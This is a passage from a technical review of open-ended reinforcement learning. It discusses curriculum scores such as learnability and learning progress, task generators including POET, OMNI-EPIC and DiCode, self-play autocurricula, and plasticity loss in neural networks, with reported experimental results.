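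| Collect jungle planks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Craft an iron tool | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Dig up dirt | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The coin flip has the highest possible learnability, even though there is nothing to learn. In the planks example, from Kanitscheider and colleagues, an agent that starts near a jungle in only 20% of attempts can't succeed more often than that, however skilled it becomes. Ranking by p(1−p) puts both tasks ahead of the iron tool, the only task on which the agent is improving quickly.

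Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. This excludes a coin flip but not the T-shaped maze from the work on regret stagnation, where the agent has to guess even though the task is deterministic. The agent succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the maximum score. If a generator made enough of these mazes, they could fill the set of tasks SFL keeps, much as they took over the regret-based curriculum.

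Chance also affects success in Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark for four-legged robots. To succeed, a robot must follow movement commands and end up a certain distance from its starting point. The commands are random and sometimes make it turn, so even a Unitree Go1, one of the benchmark's robots, that walked perfectly would succeed in only about 70% of the tests. If its training attempts had the same success rate, p(1−p) would be 0.21 on flat ground it had already mastered.

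*OMNI* (2023), which builds on the Minecraft work, corrects the success rate p for successes that a random policy would also have. If a random policy succeeds with probability r, the corrected rate is (p − r)/(1 − r). This is zero for the coin flip, so the same correction would also remove the coin flip from a ranking by p(1−p). It would barely change the score for the jungle planks, because a random policy would rarely collect them.

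Measuring learning progress requires testing the same task repeatedly, which is practical for 107 items but not for a generator that rarely makes the same task twice. Noise can also look like progress. Two measurements of a coin-flip task, each based on 200 attempts, typically differ by about four percentage points. And if an agent hasn't practised a learnable task for a while, its success rate may stay flat, which makes the task look like a coin flip. Kanitscheider and colleagues kept a tenth of the sampling for tasks with lower learning-progress scores, which gives such tasks some chance of showing progress.

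In the Minecraft experiment, an agent trained on uniformly sampled tasks soon plateaued at 17 items, counting those it obtained at least 5% of the time. A bonus for collecting any item raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items not yet learned raised it to about 70. Also choosing tasks by learning progress raised it to 82, a gain of about 12 items, compared with about 53 from the bonuses. Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, but they report little variation between runs. None of the versions used p(1−p) to choose tasks.

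### More recent scores

*TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2026) tracks changes in the agent's predictions instead of its success rate. It takes 1,000 possible goals for a robot or maze agent and calculates a confidence score for each, which is the return the agent expects, averaged over many situations. It then favours the goals whose scores varied most over the last ten time steps. If five successive scores for a goal are −30, −28, −26, −24 and −22, their variance is 8. If the score stays at −26, the variance is 0. The variance would also be 0 for a coin flip once the agent's prediction has settled.

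TEACH learned faster than four alternatives across 11 tasks with success-or-failure rewards, including robot arms, a robot hand and mazes. One alternative, ProCuRL, favours goals of intermediate difficulty, so this is some evidence for measuring change instead. But ProCuRL estimated difficulty from value predictions, and Chaudhary and Behera didn't compare TEACH with SFL. Their theoretical argument also doesn't fully match their method, because it links changes in the policy to how unevenly the predicted values of different actions change, whereas TEACH tracks an average prediction over time. If every action's predicted value rises by the same amount, TEACH's score goes up even though the policy hasn't changed.

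Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, extend learnability to tasks with graded rewards. For tasks with two outcomes, p(1−p) is the variance of the return, so variance seems the natural generalisation. They found, however, that returns also varied a lot on tasks where agents did very badly. Their score is therefore

σ_task · N(μ_task; μ, σ²),

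where μ_task and σ_task are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on the task. N is a bell curve centred on μ, the average return over all stored tasks, and σ is the spread of the task averages.

If μ is 10 and σ is 4, a task with a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.30. A task with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.05, despite its more variable returns. With this score, SFL beat the strongest earlier regret-based method on Craftax, a complex survival game. The bell curve doesn't screen out tasks decided by chance, which can have average returns and a large spread.

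Monette and colleagues also propose an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each task by gradient steps. When the score is regret, they prove that a simplified version reaches an approximate local equilibrium between teacher and student, a guarantee that earlier methods lacked. The proof doesn't cover learnability, which was the better score in XLand-Minigrid. Exact regret gave by far the best results on the worst Minigrid mazes.

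All these scores rate each task separately, although practice on one task can help with others. *TRACED* adds a term to each task's score called co-learnability, which is the average fall in estimated regret on the tasks that the agent replays next. This measure is crude because the fall may have other causes. Co-learnability and the method's own regret estimate together raised the average success rate on unseen mazes by 22% relative to ACCEL after the same number of updates.

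### Where random sampling does as well

Uniform sampling works about as well as adaptive methods when a large share of random tasks already teach the agent something. Rutherford and colleagues found little difference between them in Minigrid mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60. In single-robot JaxNav, uniform sampling also matched the adaptive methods on average success. An engineer who cares about typical performance may gain little from SFL in such cases.

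The results for four-legged robots are less favourable to uniform sampling, but they also show how much depends on the range of tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues trained five robots with 14 methods on generated terrain, with five runs of each. These are some of the average success rates on kinds of terrain that no method trained on:

| Robot | Uniform | Random, mixed difficulty | Replay, positive value loss | Replay, p(1−p) | Terrain curriculum |
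|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 42.5% | 38.3% | 40.5% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | 20.4% | 27.4% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 27.7% |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Spot | 9.9% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

The two replay methods differ only in how they score tasks. The one that uses p(1−p) did better on every robot, though often by less than the variation between runs. But on easier random terrain, it did slightly worse on four of the five robots.

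Mixed-difficulty sampling shrinks the bumps, steps and slopes of each terrain by a random factor, regardless of how well the robot is doing. It beat replay with p(1−p) on three robots. Most terrain at full difficulty was too hard, so including easier terrain solved much of the problem. The terrain curriculum, a standard method in robotics, gives a robot harder ground once at least half of its attempts succeed. Like replay with p(1−p), this keeps the robot near tasks it solves some of the time, but it doesn't require storing or ranking tasks.

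Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so longer runs might change how the methods rank. On W01-TEK, 13 of the 14 methods plateaued within about the first 100 million of the 300 million training steps, regardless of how they chose tasks.

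## Can new tasks be generated without end?

Methods based on replay, regret or learnability rank tasks that a generator can already make. If the generator can make only stumps and gaps, ranking them will not produce a staircase. Researchers have tried to enlarge the task space by evolving tasks, having language models write them as programs, generating whole worlds with a neural network, and training agents against opponents that also learn. An experiment meant to show that such a process could continue without end must establish that later tasks are really new and that the agent can still learn them.

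### Terrains that evolve with the walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved tasks and agents together in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Each agent is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, and each task is a stretch of ground that may contain stumps, gaps, steps and rough patches. A short list of numbers, such as the range of stump heights, describes the terrain. A walker solves a terrain if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

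POET starts with level ground and one untrained walker. It builds up a collection of terrains, each with its own walker, by repeating three steps:

1. It copies terrains whose walkers score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers slightly. A copy can join the collection only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, and POET gives priority to copies that differ most from earlier terrains.
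2. It trains each walker on its own terrain. The training method tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored best.
3. It tests walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

The third step lets a walker benefit from practice on a terrain it has never seen. In one run, the walker on level ground had learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET copied the terrain and added small stumps, where the crouching walker often stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved a copy of this upright walker back to the level ground. With further training it scored 349 there, while the original walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers,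 POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest of three difficulty classes.

When new walkers trained directly on three of the terrains that POET had solved, the best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first big obstacle, because a fall costs 100 points. Training on a sequence of gradually harder terrains leading straight to the target, with the same training budget as POET, worked for some of the easier targets but not for the harder ones.

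These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a terrain it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. POET also produces specialists, so an ever-growing list of solved terrains would not mean that any single walker could cross them all.

### ANNECS: counting new challenges

The 2019 runs lasted up to 25,200 iterations, or about ten days on 256 processor cores. There was no general way to tell whether POET was still inventing anything by the end. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed one, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A new terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

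- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker from the run so far.
- Some walker eventually solves it.

A course with a wide gap counts if existing walkers get partway through it and a later one finishes it. A low bump that an early walker could already cross easily doesn't count, even if that walker has since left the collection, and neither does a wall that no walker ever climbs.

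Wang and colleagues compared five runs of the original POET with five of an enhanced version. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, shortly before the point at which the 2019 experiments had ended. The enhanced version's count rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising at 60,000, which took about 12 days on 750 cores.

Enhanced POET attributes the original POET's plateau to its limited terrain description, which allows only a few kinds of regularly shaped obstacle. In this report's terms, POET had exhausted its task space. In the enhanced version, a small neural network generates the terrain by taking a horizontal position as input and outputting the height of the ground there. Evolution can add nodes and connections to this network, so in principle the network can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

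Enhanced POET measures how much two terrains differ by comparing how the walkers rank on each, because such free-form ground has no obvious list of features to compare. With three walkers, for example, the best on a terrain gets 0.5, the second 0 and the worst −0.5.

| Terrain | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle ripples | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
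| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The walkers rank in the same order on the ripples as on level ground, so the distance between those two terrains is 0, however different they look. On the stumps the order is reversed, which gives a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy on the flat but does well among stumps, so a reversal suggests that the terrain requires a different skill. The measure works for any kind of task, but on the original terrains POET needed 82% more computation with it than with a measure designed by hand for them to reach the same diversity and difficulty.

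The two versions differ in their terrain description, novelty measure and transfer rule, so the experiment can't show which change caused the longer growth, though the terrain description is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to harder terrains, which take longer to solve before POET can copy them. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, when there is no new terrain left that this walker could physically cross.

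### Learnable but pointless tasks

A richer generator can also make endless trivial variations. An agent that can carry two pieces of wood could then learn to carry three, four and five, and each would look like progress. To screen out such tasks, *OMNI* gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others a person would find interesting to learn next. OMNI samples tasks by learning progress but multiplies the weight of any task the model considers boring by 0.001.

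The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20%.

| How the method chose tasks | Learned, of 105 possible tasks | Learned, of 15 interesting tasks |
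|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 |

The agent trained with the language model's advice also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practised them. Perhaps an agent that is good at collecting wood needs little extra training to collect more of it.

However, the researchers decided in advance that repeats were boring, and they gave the language model examples of how to choose. A version with a built-in list of the interesting tasks did about as well. So the experiment shows that the model could tell interesting tasks from boring ones as the researchers had defined them, but not that it could spot a valuable task that nobody had thought of.

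In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen, such as finding the coffee machine or slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked for success. The number of possible tasks was unlimited. After a million steps, the agent had learned 13 tasks to a success rate of at least 60%. An agent that used learning progress on random tasks had learned 2, and one that used uniform sampling had learned none. However, the researchers tested each agent only on tasks its own method had sampled, and random tasks could require up to ten stages in order, so some of the lead may reflect easier tasks.

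*OMNI* also warns that a language model's measure of what is interesting will probably develop flaws if a task generator optimises for it. The paper suggests correcting the model with further human judgments.

### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of task ingredients. Language models write each task as a Python program that sets up and moves the objects, gives the reward and determines when an attempt ends. For example, "kick the ball into the moving target" and "steer the ball around the moving target" can share a world and differ only in the reward.

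One round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task from its archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including failures. A language model uses these to propose a new task in words.
2. A language model turns the proposal into code and gets up to five chances to fix errors.
3. A language model compares the result with similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
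4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. A separate piece of generated code checks for success. If the agent fails, the system may modify the task and try again. The task eventually enters the archive as a success or a failure.

In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then combined the two, and the robot learned that task too. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the box out of later platform tasks.

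Faldor and colleagues tested the novelty of generated tasks over a longer run than they used to test learning. In the long run of 200 iterations, they trained no agents and assumed that agents would succeed at every task. The tasks spread from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, but the run did not test whether a robot could learn them. They also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the robots completed 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting.

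To measure progress in the short runs, they added a third condition to ANNECS, that a language model must rate the new task as interesting compared with those already solved. The count rose "for as long as we could afford to run it", and faster than in versions without the archive or without the interest checks.

That result is weaker evidence than Enhanced POET's because the runs were short and the measure favours a system that already filters its tasks with the same kind of judge. The number of solved tasks is also uncertain, because the automatic check for success agreed with human evaluations only 72.7% of the time.

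Faldor and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task, as in POET, and don't claim that any specialist can do another's task. They also point out that the simulator limits what the programs can express. A system able to modify its simulator or write a new one could in principle create any task a computer can run. Useful tasks would be harder to find in a space that large, though new ones would not. *SPADE*, by Liu and colleagues, applies the same idea, writing environments as code, to language models that train themselves.

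### Writing the missing steps in Craftax

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses generated code more narrowly, to train one agent to play one difficult game, Craftax. Players gather resources, make tools and armour, and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. In the paper's method, DiCode, a language model writes practice levels as code that can change the map, starting equipment, combat rules and goal.

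DiCode bases each new level on an earlier one that the agent solves at least half the time. Any levels already derived from that one must all have success rates below 25%, meaning that the step up in difficulty was too large. A language model writes the new level using a description of the earlier one and the agent's success rates on that level and in the full game. It might first write a level with workstations and materials already in place, so that the agent can practise making iron armour. Later versions remove this help or add enemies.

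Reaching a level's goal earns the agent a bonus of at least twice its average return in the full game. Without the bonus, the agent could ignore the goal and collect the game's easy rewards. The level would then look too hard only because the agent wasn't trying to solve it. The agent also spends a fifth of its training in the full game.

After 2 billion steps, agents trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds, over eight runs. The strongest alternative, ordinary reinforcement learning with no curriculum, reached 41.59, so level replay and Sampling For Learnability gave no advantage here. Those two methods could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the order of skills. This is good evidence that the range of tasks a generator can produce may matter more than how a curriculum method chooses among them.

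The largest gains were on skills that come late in the game. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They beat one kind of enemy there in 15% of attempts and another in 11%, while the other agents never beat either.

The researchers also removed or weakened parts of the method, with five runs for each change:

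| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method, 235-billion-parameter language model | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model sees neither the earlier level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

The gain disappeared when the language model wrote code for levels without information about the agent, and nearly disappeared when the model could not change the starting conditions or rules. Choosing the earlier level at random lowered the average by only about two points, but success against the two late enemies fell below 1%.

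The tasks stayed learnable, since the agent's average success rate on its training levels remained near 50%. Levels decided by luck would give the same figure, as the paper acknowledges, but the agent's improvement on unseen worlds makes that explanation unlikely. The evidence for novelty is more qualitative. A map of the archive and selected examples show levels moving from crafting to combat and exploration, which is a sensible progression towards the end of Craftax. But DiCode relies on a fixed game engine and can't invent entirely new mechanics, so it could help an agent master the game without giving it anything to learn afterwards.

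### Generated worlds

A neural network that generates the world itself could avoid the limits of a hand-built engine. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces interactive 3D worlds from text descriptions. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions, converses and acts in many virtual worlds. The agent could carry out tasks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds it had not seen before. *SIMA 2* also reports that the agent improved in new environments using only experience it had generated itself.

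This goes beyond choosing tasks from a human-made list, but it doesn't show that learning continues without end. An agent could improve in one generated world until it has nothing left to learn there. Showing continuing novelty would require a measure like ANNECS, applied over a long series of worlds.

Generated worlds also make success harder to check. A program running in a physics simulator can look up whether the box is on the platform, but a world made of generated images may have no such record, so something has to judge success from the images. Faldor and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found the models then available weren't accurate enough. *SIMA 2* still lists checking whether a goal has been met as a difficulty in very long tasks. Learned worlds can also break their own rules, and an agent might learn to exploit the errors, which is partly why DiCode keeps its hand-built engine.

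### Opponents that keep learning

As in XLand, improving co-players can keep changing a task while the world stays the same. The best-known earlier example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2020).

Two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Neither team earned anything for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the strategies changed roughly as follows:

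1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders moved boxes to build shelters and locked them in place.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, a trick that the designers had not anticipated.
6. The hiders locked the boxes and ramps before building their shelter.

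Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, and for a long time that team could learn to solve it. Baker and colleagues identified six stages from recordings and from statistics such as how far the players moved the boxes and ramps. But once the hiders have locked everything that moves, the seekers have few options left, and a longer contest might need new kinds of object.

Rewards are a poor guide to progress in such games. If both teams improve equally, their scores may not change. If the scores do change, the players may only be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training against its latest version. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Every version beats the one before it in every game. Yet after 99 rounds of apparent improvement, version 100 plays the same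 way as version 1 and still wins only a third of its games against a random opponent.

A novelty measure that compares each strategy only with the previous one would miss the cycle, because consecutive strategies always differ even though only the first three are new. Comparing version 4 with all its predecessors reveals the repetition, and so does testing every version against a fixed set of opponents. Hide-and-seek looks less like a pure cycle, because the later strategies involve skills that the earlier players lacked. Still, the order in which the strategies appeared doesn't show whether the final players would beat all the earlier ones.

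Training against a varied population makes cycles less likely. Samvelyan's MAESTRO, for example, uses regret to pick opponents and worlds together. If the student forgets how to beat an old opponent, its regret against that opponent should rise, and the pair of opponent and world can return to training. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO's agents against agents trained by other methods and against specialists trained directly on particular laser-tag arenas or racing tracks. These tests are more informative than a win rate against the previous version. But the arenas and tracks still come from fixed generators, so a better mix of opponents can delay the exhaustion of new tasks but can't rule it out.

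### Choosing tasks by watching the agent

A large task space is of little use if the teacher can't tell which tasks the agent is ready for. Success rates are a crude guide when an agent has nearly worked out how to win but still fails every time. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) therefore show recordings of the agent to a model that can interpret video.

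Tests of the method used battles from the strategy game StarCraft, in which a team of learning agents fights a team run by the game. In one example, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last enemy. Their win rate, p, was 0%, so p(1−p) was also 0, and a teacher using that score would have dropped the task. The video model recommended more practice on it, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

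After every 10 million training steps, the video model sees a recorded battle, the current win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and it suggests the next task. A simple text-matching program replaces invalid suggestions with the closest valid task. Pantè and colleagues then gave the agents 10 million steps of practice on each of three battles that no curriculum had included. These are the average win rates over five runs:

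| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video made a large difference in the second and third battles but hardly any in the first. Random tasks also did fairly well in two of the three. With only five runs, the gap between 59% and 76% is uncertain. Agents trained from scratch with the best known settings for each battle beat the video method in two of the three, but finding those settings took about a hundred times as many steps per battle as the whole curriculum.

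The video model in Pantè and colleagues' method chooses from 12 maps and 10 difficulty settings, which allow at most 120 combinations, although they call the curricula open-ended. Each curriculum used 16 tasks. The list of earlier tasks lets the model avoid repeats, but the experiment measured how well the agents learned, not how long the model could keep choosing new tasks. The recordings could help a teacher find learnable tasks that success rates miss, but the method would also need a generator to supply tasks beyond the 120.

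## Can a network lose the ability to learn while suitable tasks remain?

Yes, an agent with an endless supply of new, learnable tasks may still stop improving if long training has made its network slow to change. A network's ability to keep learning from new data is called its *plasticity*. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), a network has lost plasticity when it can't optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. The loss isn't necessarily permanent. It also differs from forgetting, because a network may remember its old skills and still struggle to learn a new one.

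*On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023) gives a small example. A network first learned to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It then trained on a much easier version, in which added squares revealed the correct class. When it went back to the original photographs, it learned more slowly than a new network and ended up less accurate for the same amount of computation.

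### Early evidence

In the main early demonstration, described in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks learned a much longer sequence of 2,000 tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet photographs. With the largest step size, which changes the weights most at each update, the networks ended up less accurate than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Dohare and colleagues found in a further study, published in 2024, that standard deep networks lose all plasticity within a few million updates on tasks of this kind.

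A reinforcement learning agent's data changes as its policy changes, even within a single game. Many agents train on samples from a replay buffer of past experience. The buffer fills gradually, so they train on the earliest experience more often than on later experience. The survey describes 2022 work by Nikishin and colleagues, who called the resulting overfitting *primacy bias*. In one test, far too many updates during 100 early steps harmed an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps.

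### What changes inside the network

The survey lists three mechanisms, which don't always occur together.

*Units stop responding.* A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so training can't revive it directly. Researchers often count *dormant* units instead, using a measure from Sokar and colleagues (2023). A unit is dormant if its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, is below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a unit with an average activity of 0.004 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.008 and is dormant.

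Weights grow, which is easy to track by measuring their average absolute size. Many networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard range. The overall size of the weights before this step then has little effect on the output, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

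*Internal features become less diverse.* To measure this, researchers record a late layer's outputs for many inputs and estimate the *rank* of the features, which is the number of independent directions in which the outputs vary. Suppose a layer has three features, where the second is always twice the first and the third is always three times the first. The layer's rank is one, so the later parts of the network receive only one independent value for each input.

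None of these explains the problem alone. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tracked dormant units and weight size in language models. In a model with 53 million parameters, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in a model with 12 million parameters, which lost the most plasticity of the three they examined closely, the share of dormant units stopped rising early on while learning kept getting worse. Weight size didn't reliably track the loss either. In a model with 106 million parameters, the weights shrank for twelve rounds of training just after the model's ability to learn had begun to decline.

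### Does the problem go away in larger networks?

Larger networks lose plasticity later, but there is no sign yet of a size at which they stop losing it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language. They repeated the cycle with fresh text up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the main model.

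At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began straight after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the onset,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Those predictions reach well beyond the largest model tested, and two of the eight models fitted the curve poorly.

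Three of the smaller models also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and they lost plasticity too. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, sampling uniformly from a fixed task space won't prevent plasticity loss.

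The losses were small, though, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its own state after the first cycle, not with an untrained network. A model trained on eight languages may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one, in which case it hasn't lost plasticity by the stricter definition. They did establish that the benefit of earlier training peaks and then shrinks.

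In reinforcement learning, recent evidence comes from much smaller problems. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Plasticity loss was strongest early in training. Noise could speed up this loss on harder tasks, but it sometimes helped preserve plasticity on easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates were unstable, rather than because of plasticity loss. These estimates are trained partly on the agent's own predictions for later states, so errors can compound. Neither study covers a large network in a very long reinforcement learning run, which is the case most relevant to open-ended training.

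### Remedies and their costs

The crudest remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random values. An agent with a replay buffer can then relearn from stored experience, but its performance drops until it has done so. An agent that discards its experience after each update, as in ordinary policy-gradient training, has to collect new experience. *AltNet* (2025) describes a method for avoiding the drop, Reset Deep Ensembles, which keeps several networks and resets them one at a time. The drawback is having to train several networks instead of one.

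Resetting only part of a network, which is meant to preserve what the rest has learned, may not preserve much. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) reports that keeping the first one or two blocks of a pretrained network and resetting the rest did not speed up training compared with a full reset.

Continual backpropagation, the method proposed in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, works on a smaller scale by tracking which units the network uses least and reinitialising a few of them as training goes on. This avoids sudden drops, but the program has to estimate which units are dispensable, and a rarely active unit may still matter for a rare task. The method kept networks learning through the long image sequences, though its reinforcement learning test was only preliminary.

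Regularisation limits weight growth, usually through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 result that stronger weight decay improves plasticity in language models but raises their error at the end of pretraining. Their own models lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, which many researchers use to keep learning stable, and a common level of weight decay.

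Combining methods for preserving plasticity doesn't necessarily work better than using one alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that such methods helped on the two harder control tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. But resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every noise level they tested.

A developer can also train a fresh network to imitate the old one and then let it continue learning, as the XLand project did between generations. This keeps much of the old agent's skill but discards the weights that had become less able to learn. It takes extra computation because the old network has to run alongside the new one.

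### A plateau that moved in Craftax

A long plateau doesn't prove that a network has lost plasticity or that the tasks have run out. *Craftax* (2024) introduced a game on which existing exploration and environment-design methods made no material progress. The best published result stood at 20.6% of the maximum return, and DiCode's practice levels brought an agent to about 21%.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) reported an agent with a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. The agent made armour, learned to cast fireballs and reached the sixth dungeon level. It used PPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, and a 14-million-parameter network with memory, trained from scratch for 20 billion steps.

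Cornelisse analyses the game in terms of *reachability*, meaning which new achievements an agent is likely to stumble upon after each update. When she ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes, it managed only 14 of the game's 67 achievements even once and entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of episodes. Over thousands of episodes, that is often enough for an agent to learn from. Each skill then brings others within reach, as collecting wood does for making a pickaxe. This shows how an agent can get far without a teacher choosing its tasks. But reachability alone can't account for the jump from about 20% to 71%, because earlier agents faced the same chain of achievements.

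More computation helped another agent. A month later, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) reached 54.0% in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* with A2C, an older and simpler policy-gradient method. They first ran many small experiments to find the best way to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more experience. Under the formula they fitted, a tenfold increase in the budget should go toward about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and about 3.7 times as many frames. They credit this allocation for their result, though the final agents also trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the agent that scored 20.6%.

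Cornelisse's agent scored higher with about a seventh as much experience, so the amount of training isn't the whole explanation either. The two agents differed in algorithm, network and settings, and her score may come from a single recorded game, whereas Zheng and colleagues evaluated their agent on 1,024 reserved worlds. Even so, both results came with nothing added to the game, which shows that an exhausted task space did not cause the earlier plateau.

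Zheng and colleagues also found a stall that could easily be mistaken for a loss of plasticity. Early in training, their agents learned to fight enemies. Later the agents discovered the dungeon, which gives more reward, and stopped fighting on the way there, although fighting still earned rewards. For a while, smaller networks did better than larger ones. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, and a small network processes more frames on the same budget. They compare this to the interference between tasks that Schaul and colleagues described. A new network would probably go through the same phase, so a reset wouldn't fix it.

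### The fresh-network test

To test whether the network or its tasks caused a stall in learning, an experimenter can train a new network of the same design on the tasks the old one was getting when it stalled. If the new network overtakes the old one after the same number of updates, there was still something to learn from the tasks, and the old network was failing to learn it.

If the new network fails, the result is ambiguous because late tasks are often too hard for an untrained network, as POET's difficult terrains were for new walkers. A fairer test first trains the new network to imitate the old one until both perform equally well. Suppose an agent has stalled at solving 60% of large mazes. The experimenter makes a new network that also solves 60%, then trains both on the same mazes with the same settings.

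| Old network | New network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60% | Rises to 75% | The old network had lost plasticity |
| Stays at 60% | Stays at 60% | The tasks, the rewards or the size of the network |
| Rises to 75% | Rises to 75% | The original training settings |

In the second case, a larger network that imitates the same agent can help narrow down the cause. If the larger network improves on the same mazes, the original design was too small.

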